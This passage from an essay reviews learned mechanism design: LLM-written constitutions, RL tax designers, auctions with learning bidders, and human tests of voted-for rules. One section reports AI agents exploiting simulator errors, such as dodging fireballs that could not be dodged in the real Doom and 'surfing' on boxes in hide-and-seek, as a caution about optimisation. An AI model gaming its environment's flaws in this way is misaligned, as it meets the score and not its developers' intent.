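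The search also had advantages over the voters. Its prompt contained the scoring formula and stated that the group does best when everyone contributes fully. It could test 30 rounds of revisions, while the voters had four meetings per public goods game. The gap could come from the voters' reluctance to punish, but also from their lack of information and practice. An experiment could separate these explanations by offering punishment ready-made. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), for example, language-model agents choose each round between a group whose members can pay to reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions.

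It is also doubtful that actual punishment produced the higher scores. The score subtracts tokens spent on punishment, and the figures for the evolved rules imply that agents spent almost none. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the agents might have obeyed the first rule, "contribute 10", even without it. Niranjani and colleagues did not test the evolved rules without the punishment rule.

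### What readers can find in the rules

Anyone can read these constitutions and see what they require, which is impossible with RegretNet's weights. Mechanisms written as code can be read in the same way. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a search over such mechanisms rediscovered Myerson's auction.

Reading the code can also expose a flaw that testing missed. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025), a language model wrote code that places two facilities, such as libraries, along a road after people report where they live. The code splits people into a left half and a right half, then puts a library at the weighted median of each half, counting some people's locations more than others'. Nobody could gain by lying in the setting used for the search, which had five people and fixed weights.

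The researchers read the code and constructed a case where somebody could gain by lying. Scaled up to a 13-kilometre road, the case has six people living at kilometres 0, 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the first three each have five times the weight of the others. If everyone is honest, the rule puts the two libraries at kilometres 1 and 12. If the person at 10 claims to live just beyond 11, the rule counts that person in the right half, where they outweigh everyone else, and puts the second library at the false address. The liar's walk shrinks from 2 kilometres to just over 1. A regret test on five people would never have included this six-person case.

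Readable rules can still have effects that are hard to predict from their text. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a hospital whose staff can exaggerate how ill patients are to collect higher payments. Stricter audits stopped the exaggeration, but the staff then selected easy patients more than twice as often. This shift became clear only in the simulation, because nothing in an audit rule refers to patient selection.

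The same researchers had a language model revise the hospital's rules as short programs that an official could check line by line. The best program eliminated the exaggeration, halved rejections and kept most of the funds that a profit-oriented baseline earned. But the search could also edit some of the formulas for how staff respond, including how strongly coders react to the risk of a penalty. So some of the improvement may come from better-behaved simulated staff, and an official could not tell how much by checking the hospital's rules alone.

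### When the same model writes and follows the rules

A tax changes what participants earn whether or not they agree with it, but a rule in a constitution works only if agents obey it. In the original public goods game, an agent earns 15 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully, and 22.5 if it alone contributes nothing. The evolved rules offset that gain only slightly, since each punisher takes three tokens from the free-rider and agents may never punish at all. Language models are trained to follow instructions, which may explain the high scores better than any incentive does. None of the constitution experiments tested a group in which only some agents had the constitution in their prompts.

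Using the same model to write and follow the rules adds to the uncertainty. GPT-OSS-120B wrote and followed the evolved constitutions, and Llama played both the tax designer and the workers. In Huh and Mohapatra (2025), *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, a designer based on Google's Gemma model adds statements to the prompts of players based on the same model. A model may write instructions in a form that it follows well but another model would not. It may also overlook the same loopholes in both roles, which would make flawed rules look secure.

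Experiments with hand-written institutions give some idea of how much the choice of model matters. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing only the rules altered simulated outcomes about as much as large differences between model families did. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) gave the same tasks to teams of agents organised like seven historical governments. The structure based on Tang-dynasty China, in which a reviewer can send plans back for revision, had the highest success rate of the seven with the model MiniMax M2.5 (88 per cent) and the lowest with Gemini 2.5 Flash (27 per cent).

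## Do learned rules still work when the simulation or the participants change?

Learned taxes and auctions could depend on their training conditions as much as the Tang-dynasty structure depended on the choice of language model. The economy may differ from the simulated one, the participants may learn by a different method, or one participant may stop using the method that all the others use. Rules that still work after one of these changes can fail after another.

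### Taking a tax to another economy

Zheng and colleagues trained tax designers in 12 settings, which combined six versions of Gather-Trade-Build with two objectives. They repeated the training 5 or 10 times in each setting and measured the distance between every pair of learned schedules. For seven tax rates τ and τ′, this distance is:

d = √[(τ₁ − τ′₁)² + … + (τ₇ − τ′₇)²]

The median distance was 0.15 between runs in the same setting and 0.57 between runs in different settings. If the rates run from 0 to 1, these distances correspond to gaps of about 6 and 22 percentage points in every bracket. In 98 per cent of random comparisons, a pair of runs from different settings was farther apart than a pair from the same setting.

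On maps divided by water, Zheng and colleagues found that changing which workers started in the half with more resources could reverse part of the tax schedule. When the two most skilled workers started there and the objective was equality times productivity, the designer taxed income between 204 and 510 coins less than income below 84 coins. When they started in the other half, it taxed the higher range more.

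Zheng and colleagues believe the method adapts usefully to each economy, but it may be tailoring each schedule to details, such as where people start, that a government could never match to its own country. The distances are consistent with both explanations, because they measure how much the schedules differ, not how much welfare is lost by using the wrong one. For example, if nobody earns enough to reach the top bracket, its rate can take any value without affecting welfare. Part of the 0.57 also comes from comparing designers with different objectives.

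To tell the two readings apart, researchers would have to apply one setting's schedule in another, let the workers adapt, and compare welfare with that under the schedule learned there. The labour tax shows what such a test could reveal. The elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds to tax, is 1 in the original example. With an elasticity of e, revenue is proportional to t(1 − t)^e, and the best tax rate is 1/(1 + e). The table gives revenue as a share of the most that each economy could raise:

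| Tax rate | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (best for the first economy) | 100% | 59% |
| 25% (best for the second economy) | 75% | 100% |
| 35% | 91% | 91% |

Whether a rule transfers depends on which features of the economy change. Moving the 50 per cent tax to the second economy loses 41 per cent of the possible revenue. But if the two economies differed only in wages, the best rate would be 50 per cent in both, and the move would lose nothing.

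The learned taxes achieved high welfare on all six maps, but Zheng and colleagues trained a new designer for each, so the results are no evidence that any single schedule would work on several maps. In principle, a trained designer could observe incomes and prices in a new economy and adjust its rates. But Gasztowtt and colleagues blanked out those observations without hurting performance, which suggests that the designer makes little use of them. Brero and colleagues did run a transfer test on their display rules, and their fixed price cap left no seller able to make a profit once costs had risen above it.

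### Bidders who learn to bid low

Auctions provide better evidence on what happens when participants learn differently. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two Q-learning bidders who both valued an item at 1. The bidders had no memory of earlier auctions and kept only one estimate for each possible bid. For a single auction, theory predicts that both bidders will offer the highest available amount below 1, whether the format is first-price or second-price. Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, bidders converged to that level in second-price auctions, but the average bid in first-price auctions ended up at 0.24.

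Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the difference mainly to what the winner learns. In a first-price auction, the winner can gain by lowering its bid until it barely wins, so after experimenting, the two bidders tend to end up at a low bid again. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it gains nothing by bidding lower.

They also found that bids in the first-price auction rose to the competitive level when bidders were told the lowest bid that would have won. Suppose both bidders offer 0.3, so that each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. After some experiments, both move to 0.4 and earn 0.30. If they update their payoff estimates only for the bids they place, 0.3 still looks better than 0.4, because its estimate dates from when both bid 0.3. They soon go back to 0.3. If they also know the lowest bid that would have won, each can work out that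 0.3 would now lose every auction, and its estimate falls towards zero. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions to the first-price format.

A designer trained with these bidders would learn to avoid first-price auctions, or at least to reveal the lowest winning bid. Both measures might be unnecessary with other bidders. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) reproduced the low bids but found that this result was not robust when the two Q-learners used different settings. They saw no collusion when a Q-learner faced another popular kind of learning algorithm.

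Bichler and colleagues still found a reason to prefer second-price auctions, but it depends on what bidders want. Advertising agencies often try to maximise return on investment, which is profit divided by the price paid. If Anna values an item at 8 and wins a first-price auction with a bid of 6, her profit is 2 and her return is one third. Winning with a bid of 4 would double her profit but triple her return, so she has a stronger reason to bid low if she cares about return. In a second-price auction, her best bid is still 8. With few competitors, the second-price auction therefore raised more revenue even when bidders had reached equilibrium. A designer could model the bidders' learning algorithm correctly and still choose the wrong format because it assumed they had a different goal.

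### The same choice with six kinds of bidder

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) uses factorial experiments to compare bidding methods more systematically. Most factors, such as the auction format, the number of bidders or the learning rate, have a low and a high setting. The researcher runs many combinations of settings, so each run provides information about every factor. The researcher can then estimate each factor's average effect and whether it depends on another factor.

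Rawat ran 3,200 simulations in six experiments. Two experiments used Q-learning. Two used contextual bandits, which use what the bidder observes to learn which bid earns the most in the current auction, and ignore the bid's effect on later auctions. The last two used budget pacing, in which a bidder has a fixed budget for 1,000 auctions. The bidder multiplies its value for each item by a number that falls when the bidder is spending too fast and rises when it is spending too slowly. In the table, "related values" means that a bidder's value can depend partly on information other bidders have.

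| Bidders | Runs | First-price revenue compared with second-price | Effect of four bidders instead of two, as a share of average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, everyone's value is 1 | 1,024 | +0.8% (not significant) | +21% |
| Q-learning, related values | 192 | −11.0% | +24% |
| LinUCB bandit, related values | 768 | −19.0% | +57% |
| Thompson sampling bandit, related values | 192 | −8.7% | +21% |
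| Budget pacing, multiplicative updates | 512 | +9.0% | +54% |
| Budget pacing, proportional-integral controller | 512 | +28.7% | +37% |

In the first four experiments, theory predicts equal revenue from the two formats, so the gaps come from how the bidders learn. More competition raised revenue in all six experiments and had the largest effect in the first four. In the two with budget pacing, the size of the budget had the largest effect. Quadrupling it raised revenue by 94 per cent of the average in one experiment and 72 per cent in the other.

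The 0.8 per cent in the first row averages two opposite effects. According to Rawat's coefficients, first-price auctions raised about 0.06 more than second-price auctions with two bidders and about 0.05 less with four. Banchio and Skrzypacz also studied two bidders, but in their study first-price auctions did far worse. Their result may occur only with a particular combination of settings, which would fit what Bichler and colleagues found. Rawat's simulations were also only a tenth as long and used bid steps twice as large.

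Rawat's first experiment did not clearly reproduce the remedy's benefit either. Some bidders updated their estimates for all bids after every auction, as Banchio and Skrzypacz's extra information allows. Revenue was about 9 per cent higher on average with bidders who updated only the estimate for the bid they had placed. Judging by the coefficients, it was also slightly higher with these bidders in first-price auctions alone.

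Minimum prices had inconsistent effects too. A minimum of 0.5 raised revenue by about 6 per cent with the first group of Q-learners, while a minimum of 0.3 lowered it by about 19 per cent with bidders using Thompson sampling. Many learned auctions rely on minimum prices, so a designer trained with one kind of bidder could easily set a minimum that reduces revenue with another.

The comparison between auction formats can even depend on when revenue is measured. For Q-learners with related values, first-price auctions raised 0.432 at the end of training, while second-price auctions raised 0.486. Over the whole run, first-price auctions raised more, 0.546 compared with 0.521, but this difference was not statistically significant. If bidders keep changing their software, a seller may never see the end-of-training results.

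### Low bids with different causes

Rawat warns that budget pacing can look like collusion, since both produce bids well below what the items are worth. If a platform responded by switching from first-price to second-price auctions, average revenues in the experiments suggest that its revenue would rise by about 23 per cent if the bidders were LinUCB bandits, but fall by about 22 per cent if they used the proportional-integral controller.

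The pacing formula suggests why. A pacing bidder lowers its bids only to make its money last. If it has plenty of money, it bids close to its full value, and a first-price auction charges it that bid. With the larger budgets, Rawat's coefficients for the proportional-integral controller imply that first-price auctions raised about 41 per cent more than second-price auctions. With the smaller budgets, the difference was about 6 per cent, because the budget limits total spending in either format.

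Rawat concludes that sellers should choose the format according to the bidding technology in use. This is sensible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the technology. The pacing bidders had budgets and drew their values from a different distribution, in which some bidders tended to value items more than others. In the three experiments with related values, which offer the cleanest comparison, the second-price format did better with all three algorithms. An experiment that gave budgets and the same values to every kind of bidder would show how much of the reversal is due to the algorithm.

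The algorithms' internal settings also matter more than claimed. In the first Q-learning experiment, the weight on future profits had the second-largest effect on revenue, and raising it from 0 to 0.95 cut revenue by about 11 per cent. Rawat also didn't test deep RL or language-model bidders, so a platform whose advertisers use them can't rely on the table to choose the right format.

### One participant who learns differently

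In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) change only one participant, whereas the studies discussed so far change whole groups. They study an algorithm that leads a group to the outcome with the highest total payoff, even though each player sees only its own actions and payoffs.

Each player is in one of two states, called content and discontent. A content player almost always repeats its current action, but usually becomes discontent if its payoff changes. A discontent player tries actions at random. After receiving a payoff u between 0 and 1, it becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), where ε is a small number, so high payoffs make it more likely to settle. The probability that all N players settle on the same outcome at once is the product of these probabilities:

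ε^(N − total payoff)

Outcomes with a higher total are therefore much easier to settle into, and as ε approaches zero the players spend almost all their time at the one with the highest total. This works if every group of players can affect the payoff of somebody outside it and everyone uses the algorithm.

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, Player 1's first:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
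|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| Player 1 plays B | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If both players use the algorithm, they settle on A and A, for a total of 1. A faulty Player 1 might always play A, its part of the best outcome. Player 2's payoff then depends only on its own action, so it settles on B and the total falls to 0.8. If Player 1 acts at random, Player 2 never settles, all four outcomes occur equally often, and the average total is 0.75.

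The loss can be much larger with three players. In another of Shah and Marden's examples, the best outcome gives the players payoffs of 0, 0.9 and 0.1. When a fault leaves the third player stuck on the action this outcome requires, the first player's payoff no longer depends on the second's. The first player then switches to an action that raises its own payoff from 0 to 0.1 but lowers the second player's by 0.8. The group's total falls from 1 to 0.2.

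A selfish player can do better than a faulty one by running the same algorithm on false payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Player 1 could replace its payoffs of 0.8 and 0.5 with 0.9 and 0.02. The algorithm then maximises a total that includes the false numbers, and it settles on the outcome where Player 1 plays B and Player 2 plays A. This gives Player 1 a true payoff of 0.8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 can't detect this, because everything it observes would be the same if the false payoffs were real.

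Shah and Marden use this argument to study algorithms that rely only on each player's own actions and payoffs. They prove that if such an algorithm always leads to the highest total payoff when everyone uses it, then in some game a player gains by switching to another algorithm. They also prove that no algorithm with this limited information can protect the group from a single stubborn or random player in every game. These are worst-case results, and in many games one deviating player may do little harm.

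Shah and Marden's games have no designer. A designer may be able to prevent such deviations, because it can change payoffs and often sees what everyone does. Feeding the algorithm false payoffs has the same effect as lying to a mechanism, and strategyproof payments remove the gain from lying, even if one rival bids at random. Most learned rules outside auctions offer no such protection. If a designer has trained only with participants that all learn the same way, its results are little evidence of how its rules will work when one participant learns differently.

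### How a search finds a simulator's mistakes

The designer's search makes these problems worse. The designer picks the rules that score best in the simulator, but rules can score well because they are good or because the simulator has an error in their favour. The more rules the designer tries, the more likely it is to find a large error. Suppose every candidate is really worth 50, and the simulator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 to each score. The best of ten candidates will score about 58 on average, and the best of a thousand about 66.

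If the errors are due only to chance, the researchers can correct them by running the winning rules again with fresh seeds, which change all the random draws. The average score then drops back to 50. But fresh seeds can't correct an error that is the same in every run.

Suppose the simulated worker in the labour-tax example never supplies fewer than 3 units of labour. At a wage of 10, a real worker would supply 3 units or fewer only at tax rates of 70 per cent or more, so the simulator is exactly right at every rate below that. Checking it against data from ordinary tax rates would show a perfect fit. But at a rate of 100 per cent, the simulated worker still supplies 3 units and pays 30 in tax, more than the true maximum of 25. The designer will therefore choose a rate of 100 per cent, at which real workers would stop working.

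*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems found solutions their developers had not expected. In one case, from 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game *Doom*, then trained an agent to avoid monsters' fireballs inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some runs, and that extinguished fireballs as they began to form. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such an agent usually fails there because its strategy takes it into situations that were rare in the training data, where the imitation is wrong.

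Simulators written by hand have the same weakness. In a hide-and-seek game that Dharna and colleagues describe, the physics engine let agents push themselves when they weren't touching the ground, so the seekers learned to stand on boxes and "surf" over to the hiders' shelters. A rule designer searches for a high score in the same way as the game-playing agents in both cases, and a model of human behaviour has the least data on unusual rules.

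### What Lucas would still object to

Zheng and colleagues' claim to escape the Lucas critique holds only inside the simulator, where the program fixes the workers' tastes, skills, available actions and training algorithm. In a real economy, any of these might change in response to the policy. For instance, a high tax gives real people a reason to learn how to hide income, which the simulated workers can't do.

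How participants learn can also change with the rules. In a second-price auction, a bidder that knows an advertisement's value to it needs no learning algorithm, because its best bid is that value. In a first-price auction, it has to learn how far below that value to bid. Bichler and colleagues report that research on bandit algorithms for bidding grew after advertising exchanges moved to first-price auctions. A designer that compares the two formats while holding the bidding algorithm fixed therefore makes the mistake Lucas described, but about learning methods rather than household spending. It could avoid this by letting simulated bidders choose their algorithms, but someone would still have to list the algorithms they could choose from.

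### Training for change

One remedy is to vary the participants or their circumstances during training, though this helps only if the rules are flexible enough to make use of the variety. The best evidence here comes from Brero and colleagues' simulated marketplace, where training with randomly priced offers helped the price-dependent cap cope with new costs but did not help the fixed cap.

Testing against held-out response models can reveal which rules are fragile, though it doesn't improve them. Researchers train the designer with one kind of participant, then test the finished rules with kinds not used in training. Hinterlang and Tänzer similarly tested their interest-rate rules in eleven other economic models. Rawat's six kinds of bidder would make a good test set for learned auctions. The effects in Rawat's experiments changed sign so often that a result from a single algorithm deserves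 little confidence.

Worst-case training looks for rules that work reasonably well under every assumption on a list. In the tax table above, it would give a rate of 35 per cent, which raises 91 per cent of the possible revenue whether the elasticity is 1 or 3. The designer gives up 9 per cent to avoid a possible loss of 41 per cent. This protection does not extend to assumptions outside the list. If the elasticity were 8, a 35 per cent tax would raise only about 26 per cent of the possible revenue.

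A more ambitious approach is to learn a model of the participants from their behaviour. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a designer that can't observe participants' skills or preferences. One network infers each participant's hidden traits from the complete record of an episode. A second learns to make the same inference from a partial record, while the episode is still running. A third uses the traits to predict how the group will respond to a set of rules. The designer can then train on predicted responses as well as observed ones.

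Zhang and colleagues tested this method in three simulations. In the first, the designer placed five facilities for eight participants with different preferences. In the second, it reorganised teams of four participants who could produce and store different resources. In both, it learned faster and reached a higher final reward than designers trained with three standard RL methods. In the third, the AI Economist's four-worker economy, the learned taxes led to more equality than one of the standard methods did, with about the same productivity.

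These results are good evidence that inferring hidden traits saves data, but weaker evidence of robustness, because the experiments compare designers in the same environments where they trained. The method's mathematical justification also assumes that each participant follows a fixed policy, given its traits and the rules. A participant that changes how it learns would violate that assumption.

A learned model of people can have the same kind of flaws as the imitation of *Doom*. Zhang and colleagues limit this risk by collecting new interactions in every round of training and using them to correct the model. If the designer finds rules that work only because of a prediction error, the next round of interactions should reveal the error. In their experiments, the new interactions came from a simulator and were easy to collect. Outside a simulator, every correction would require first trying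 the faulty rules on real taxpayers or bidders.

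## Do rules learned in simulation work on people?

Researchers have tried only a few learned rules on people. In these tests, groups of four strangers play short online games for small sums of money, under a learned rule and under competing rules that people designed. The tests can show whether a rule learned with simulated participants also works with human ones, although the choices are far simpler than in a real economy.

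### The AI Economist's tax on Mechanical Turk

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested one of their learned taxes on US-based workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A session lasted about half an hour and paid $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that rose with the player's utility in the game. The average payment was $11.26. Each group of four played four five-minute games in random order, one with no tax and one each under the US schedule, the Saez tax and the learned tax.

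The researchers had to simplify Gather-Trade-Build. They tried several trading interfaces, found none usable enough, and removed trade. Moving and gathering no longer required labour, and to compensate, building a house took 15 units of labour instead of 10. The screen showed players how many more houses would be worth building in the current 30-second tax year.

The researchers also simplified the tax. The simulated designer could change its rates every year, but people faced one fixed schedule, the "Camelback", which taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins more heavily than the other schedules. Because people produced less than the AI agents, the researchers divided the income thresholds by three, so the high rates applied from about 13 to 53 coins. They chose this schedule from several that had matched or beaten the other taxes in simulation. They also mention that schedules from designers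 that chose more randomly transferred less well. If they learned this from earlier trials with people, the final test was not entirely independent of those trials.

Some people blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the agents had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues think this happened partly because there was no trade, since an agent that can trade with its neighbours has less reason to block them.

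The first batch of the experiment had 58 participants and 57 games. The learned tax did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity, and only its lead over no tax was statistically significant. The second batch had 57 participants and 68 games. For this batch, the researchers measured welfare by giving less weight to the utility of players who finished with more coins, and the learned tax did significantly better than all three alternatives. The Saez tax had been calculated with similar weights, so the measure did not obviously favour the learned tax.

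The 16 per cent advantage over the Saez tax in simulation therefore did not carry over to people. A likely reason is that the experiment with people had no trade, which had produced part of the gain in simulation.

The better result on weighted welfare is also uncertain. The paper reports each measure for only one of the two batches, so neither finding was replicated. Zheng and colleagues dropped 14 of the 125 games because total production was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of lost connections or inactive players. But production affects the scores, so if a tax made people give up, this exclusion could have removed its worst games. The statistical test for the first batch also treated each player as a separate observation, although all four players in a game share one score for equality times productivity. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the human data appeared in an earlier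 version of the paper, and call the results "somewhat equivocal".

### A rule trained to win votes

Zheng and colleagues chose the designer's objective themselves. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues instead trained a designer to find rules that people would vote for. They used the public-fund game from *The Good Shepherd*, in which four players contribute coins to a fund that grows by 60 per cent before a rule divides it. One player receives 10 coins a round, and the other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the version of the game.

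There are three standard ways to divide the fund. Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 4 each and contribute everything. The 17 coins in the fund grow to 27.2:

| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Richer player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
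| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Koster and colleagues first observed 756 people playing under these rules. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, and contributions fell from round to round. Under the libertarian rule, a player gets back 1.6 coins for each coin contributed, and contributions rose, but the player who started with more stayed ahead. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon learned to contribute, while the richer player's contributions stayed flat because that player lost coins by contributing. In the example, the richer player puts in 5 coins and gets back only 3.9.

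To train the designer, the researchers used data from about 4,000 earlier participants who had played under a variety of rules. They trained neural networks to imitate these people by predicting each player's next contribution from the game so far. People in the pilots had mostly voted for the rule that paid them more relative to their endowment, the coins they received each round. The researchers therefore gave the imitation players this probability of voting for rule A over rule B:

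P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.4(ρ_A − ρ_B)))

Here ρ is the player's total payout from the fund over ten rounds, divided by the player's endowment for one round. If ρ is higher by 1 under rule A, the player votes for A with 80 per cent probability. The designer learned by RL to win as many of these simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had been the strongest hand-made rule in a simulated tournament.

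Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The researchers deliberately gave the designer no memory, so the rule depends only on the current round and can be shown on a simple chart.

The learned rule was then tested on new players from the UK and the US, who earned up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes. After ten practice rounds with equal shares, each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival. Nobody explained the rules, so players had to work them out from experience. They then voted for the rule they wanted for four more paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so players had no reason to vote strategically.

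A breakdown in the preprint, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, shows the learned rule's share of the vote in each version of the game. The last column is for a rule trained on reward-maximising players, described below:

| Coins per round | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against the rule trained on reward-maximisers |
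|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% | 51% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% | 64% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% | 48% |
| All | 66% | 61% | 54% | 57% |

The learned rule clearly beat equal shares and the libertarian rule. Its overall lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small and came mostly from games in which everybody had 10 coins. It lost in the most unequal games, with 44 per cent of the vote. Koster and colleagues combined these games with the next most unequal ones, where the total was 47 per cent, and reported no reliable difference. However, the test in the published paper was one-sided, so it could detect a win for the learned rule but not a loss.

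The imitation players were better at predicting winners than margins. They correctly predicted the winner in 14 of the 15 comparisons with the three standard rules. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, though, they predicted a vote share of 51 to 52 per cent in every version of the game, while the human vote ranged from 44 to 65 per cent.

Koster and colleagues also compared the learned rule with human referees. They trained 61 former players to divide the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 played one game with a referee and one under the learned rule, and the learned rule won 63 per cent of the 219 votes. Referees tended to give the poorer players too little for large contributions, and were less willing to give the richer player very little. The researchers had added a delay to the learned rule, so it was no quicker than the referees.

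The referees had practised for only three games and a short refresher, whereas the designer had trained for 10,000 updates, each based on about a thousand simulated games. The result shows that the learned rule is hard for an amateur to match by improvising. An economist with time to study the data and write down a rule would be much harder to beat.

### Imitating people or simulating their incentives

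Most of the designers in earlier sections trained with participants that maximise a reward. These participants need no human data because they learn from the payoffs which actions benefit them. An imitation player instead copies what people did in similar situations, including their mistakes and any generosity, and has no goal of its own.

For comparison, Koster and colleagues trained a second designer with simulated players who, after every round, changed their contributions in whichever direction would raise their own payoff if nobody else changed theirs. These players voted by the same formula as the imitation players. When endowments were unequal, this designer learned to pay the fund mainly to the three poorer players. When real people played under this rule, the richer players soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. Of 736 people who played under both learned rules,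 57 per cent preferred the one learned from imitation players. When everyone had 10 coins, the two rules were about equally popular.

Koster and colleagues conclude that human data may be crucial, but the comparison included only one simple kind of reward-maximising player. The mechanism in *The Good Shepherd* also came from training with simulated learners, yet it did better than equal shares when people played under it.

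Imitation has its own weakness, which Lucas described. The designer searches for new rules, but the data come from people playing under old ones. The networks in Democratic AI are less vulnerable to this than the survey-based households in EconGym, because people played the training games under many different rules and the networks keep a memory of the current game. They can learn, for example, how people respond after receiving little in a round.

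Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, describe a circular problem. A designer needs a good model of people to find a good rule, but building that model requires data on how people behave under the rule. They add that a model that imitates people will fail to predict sudden shifts from one equilibrium to another, such as the jump in telephone use once enough people have telephones.

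### Learning from preferences alone

One way around the circular problem is to alternate between training and collecting data. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) did this in *HCMD-zero*, without a rival rule to train against or a formula for how people vote. They started with a random way of dividing the fund. Each group of four played two games under the same rule and voted for the game they preferred. The games differed only because people behaved differently in them, but the votes still showed what kinds of outcome people liked.

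The researchers trained networks to predict contributions and votes. The designer then competed against a copy of itself for the predicted votes, and new people played under the improved rule. This cycle ran seven times, until further training brought almost no extra simulated votes. The cycles involved 1,656 participants, who earned about $18 an hour, and the whole study cost about $40,000.

The resulting rule was similar to the one from Democratic AI, although training used only about a quarter as many games. It became harsher over the cycles. In one test case, the richer player contributed nothing and the others contributed 2 of their 8 coins. The rule gave the richer player about 17 per cent of the fund after four cycles, but only 6 per cent after seven.

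New participants gave this rule 54.3 per cent of their votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p just under 0.06). Productivity and inequality were about the same under both rules. The method can therefore find a rule about as good as a strong hand-made one without knowing that rule in advance, but the evidence that it found a better one is weak.

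A single round of imitation can be inadequate because people change their behaviour as the rule changes. Networks trained on the early cycles of data collection became steadily worse at predicting people in later cycles. Collecting new data in each cycle corrects for this, but people then have to play under unfinished rules, beginning with a random one. Balaguer and colleagues say their method is viable only where such exploration is safe, and that real applications may have to exclude harmful rules from the start.

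### Whom a majority vote leaves out

A rule can win a vote by favouring three people at the expense of a fourth. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but say it is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged are the majority, as they are in real income distributions. They also suggest adding protections for minorities to the designer's objective, and say that elected representatives should still decide which policies to adopt.

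Their first reply is reasonable for the division of income but doesn't extend to other issues. In their own experiment, the rule trained on reward-maximisers neglected the richer player, and it failed because that player could stop contributing and make everybody poorer. The richer player was protected by this ability to withhold contributions, and a minority with nothing to withhold would not have that protection.

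The formula for votes also makes players with smaller endowments cheaper to win over. To raise a player's probability of voting for a rule from 50 to 80 per cent, the designer has to pay an extra 4 coins over the game if the player's endowment is 4, but an extra 10 if it is 10. But the designer's score was the total number of votes, so a fourth vote was worth as much as a third. A designer rewarded only for winning a majority would have had no reason to try for the fourth.

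Tacchetti and colleagues concede that a simple majority vote among users of an online work platform risks disenfranchising people with legitimate minority views. They suggest choosing participants more carefully, using more sophisticated voting rules and letting people deliberate before they vote, none of which the experiments did. Still, the voters were people with money at stake, unlike the simulated personas who elected tax designers in the LLM Economist.

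### Keeping a common pool alive

A designer can avoid the problems of voting by maximising what people earn, although the resulting rule may neglect how they share it. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a pool that players can use up. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the rule hands out units to four players, who choose how much to return. Returned units grow by 40 per cent and go back into the pool. If players return five sevenths of what they receive, the pool never shrinks, and from a full pool they can keep about 57 units a round between them. If they all keep everything, they share 200 units once and the game ends.

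The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups and lasted up to 40 rounds, though players did not know the number. Their bonus depended on what they had kept up to a randomly chosen round, so they had little reason to hold back until the end. Across the experiments, average pay was about £15 an hour. Forty groups played under each of four rules:

| Rule | Groups whose pool lasted 40 rounds with all four players active |
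|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% |
| Shares in proportion to what each player last returned | 0% |
| Average of the two | 30% |
| Learned rule | 55% |

Equal shares encouraged free-riding, and the pool usually collapsed. Under the proportional rule, anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and were shut out permanently. The pool survived in 60 per cent of these groups, but always with at least one player shut out, and inequality was high.

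The designer had trained on imitations of several hundred human games. Under its rule, players kept about 150 per cent more than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. The Gini index was lower, at just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4, although the designer's objective did not include equality. The learned rule shut out players who returned little, typically for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It also shared the pool more equally when the pool was large and punished more when it was small.

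The learned rule was still hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simpler version. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the preprint of the study, give it as a formula for what player i receives:

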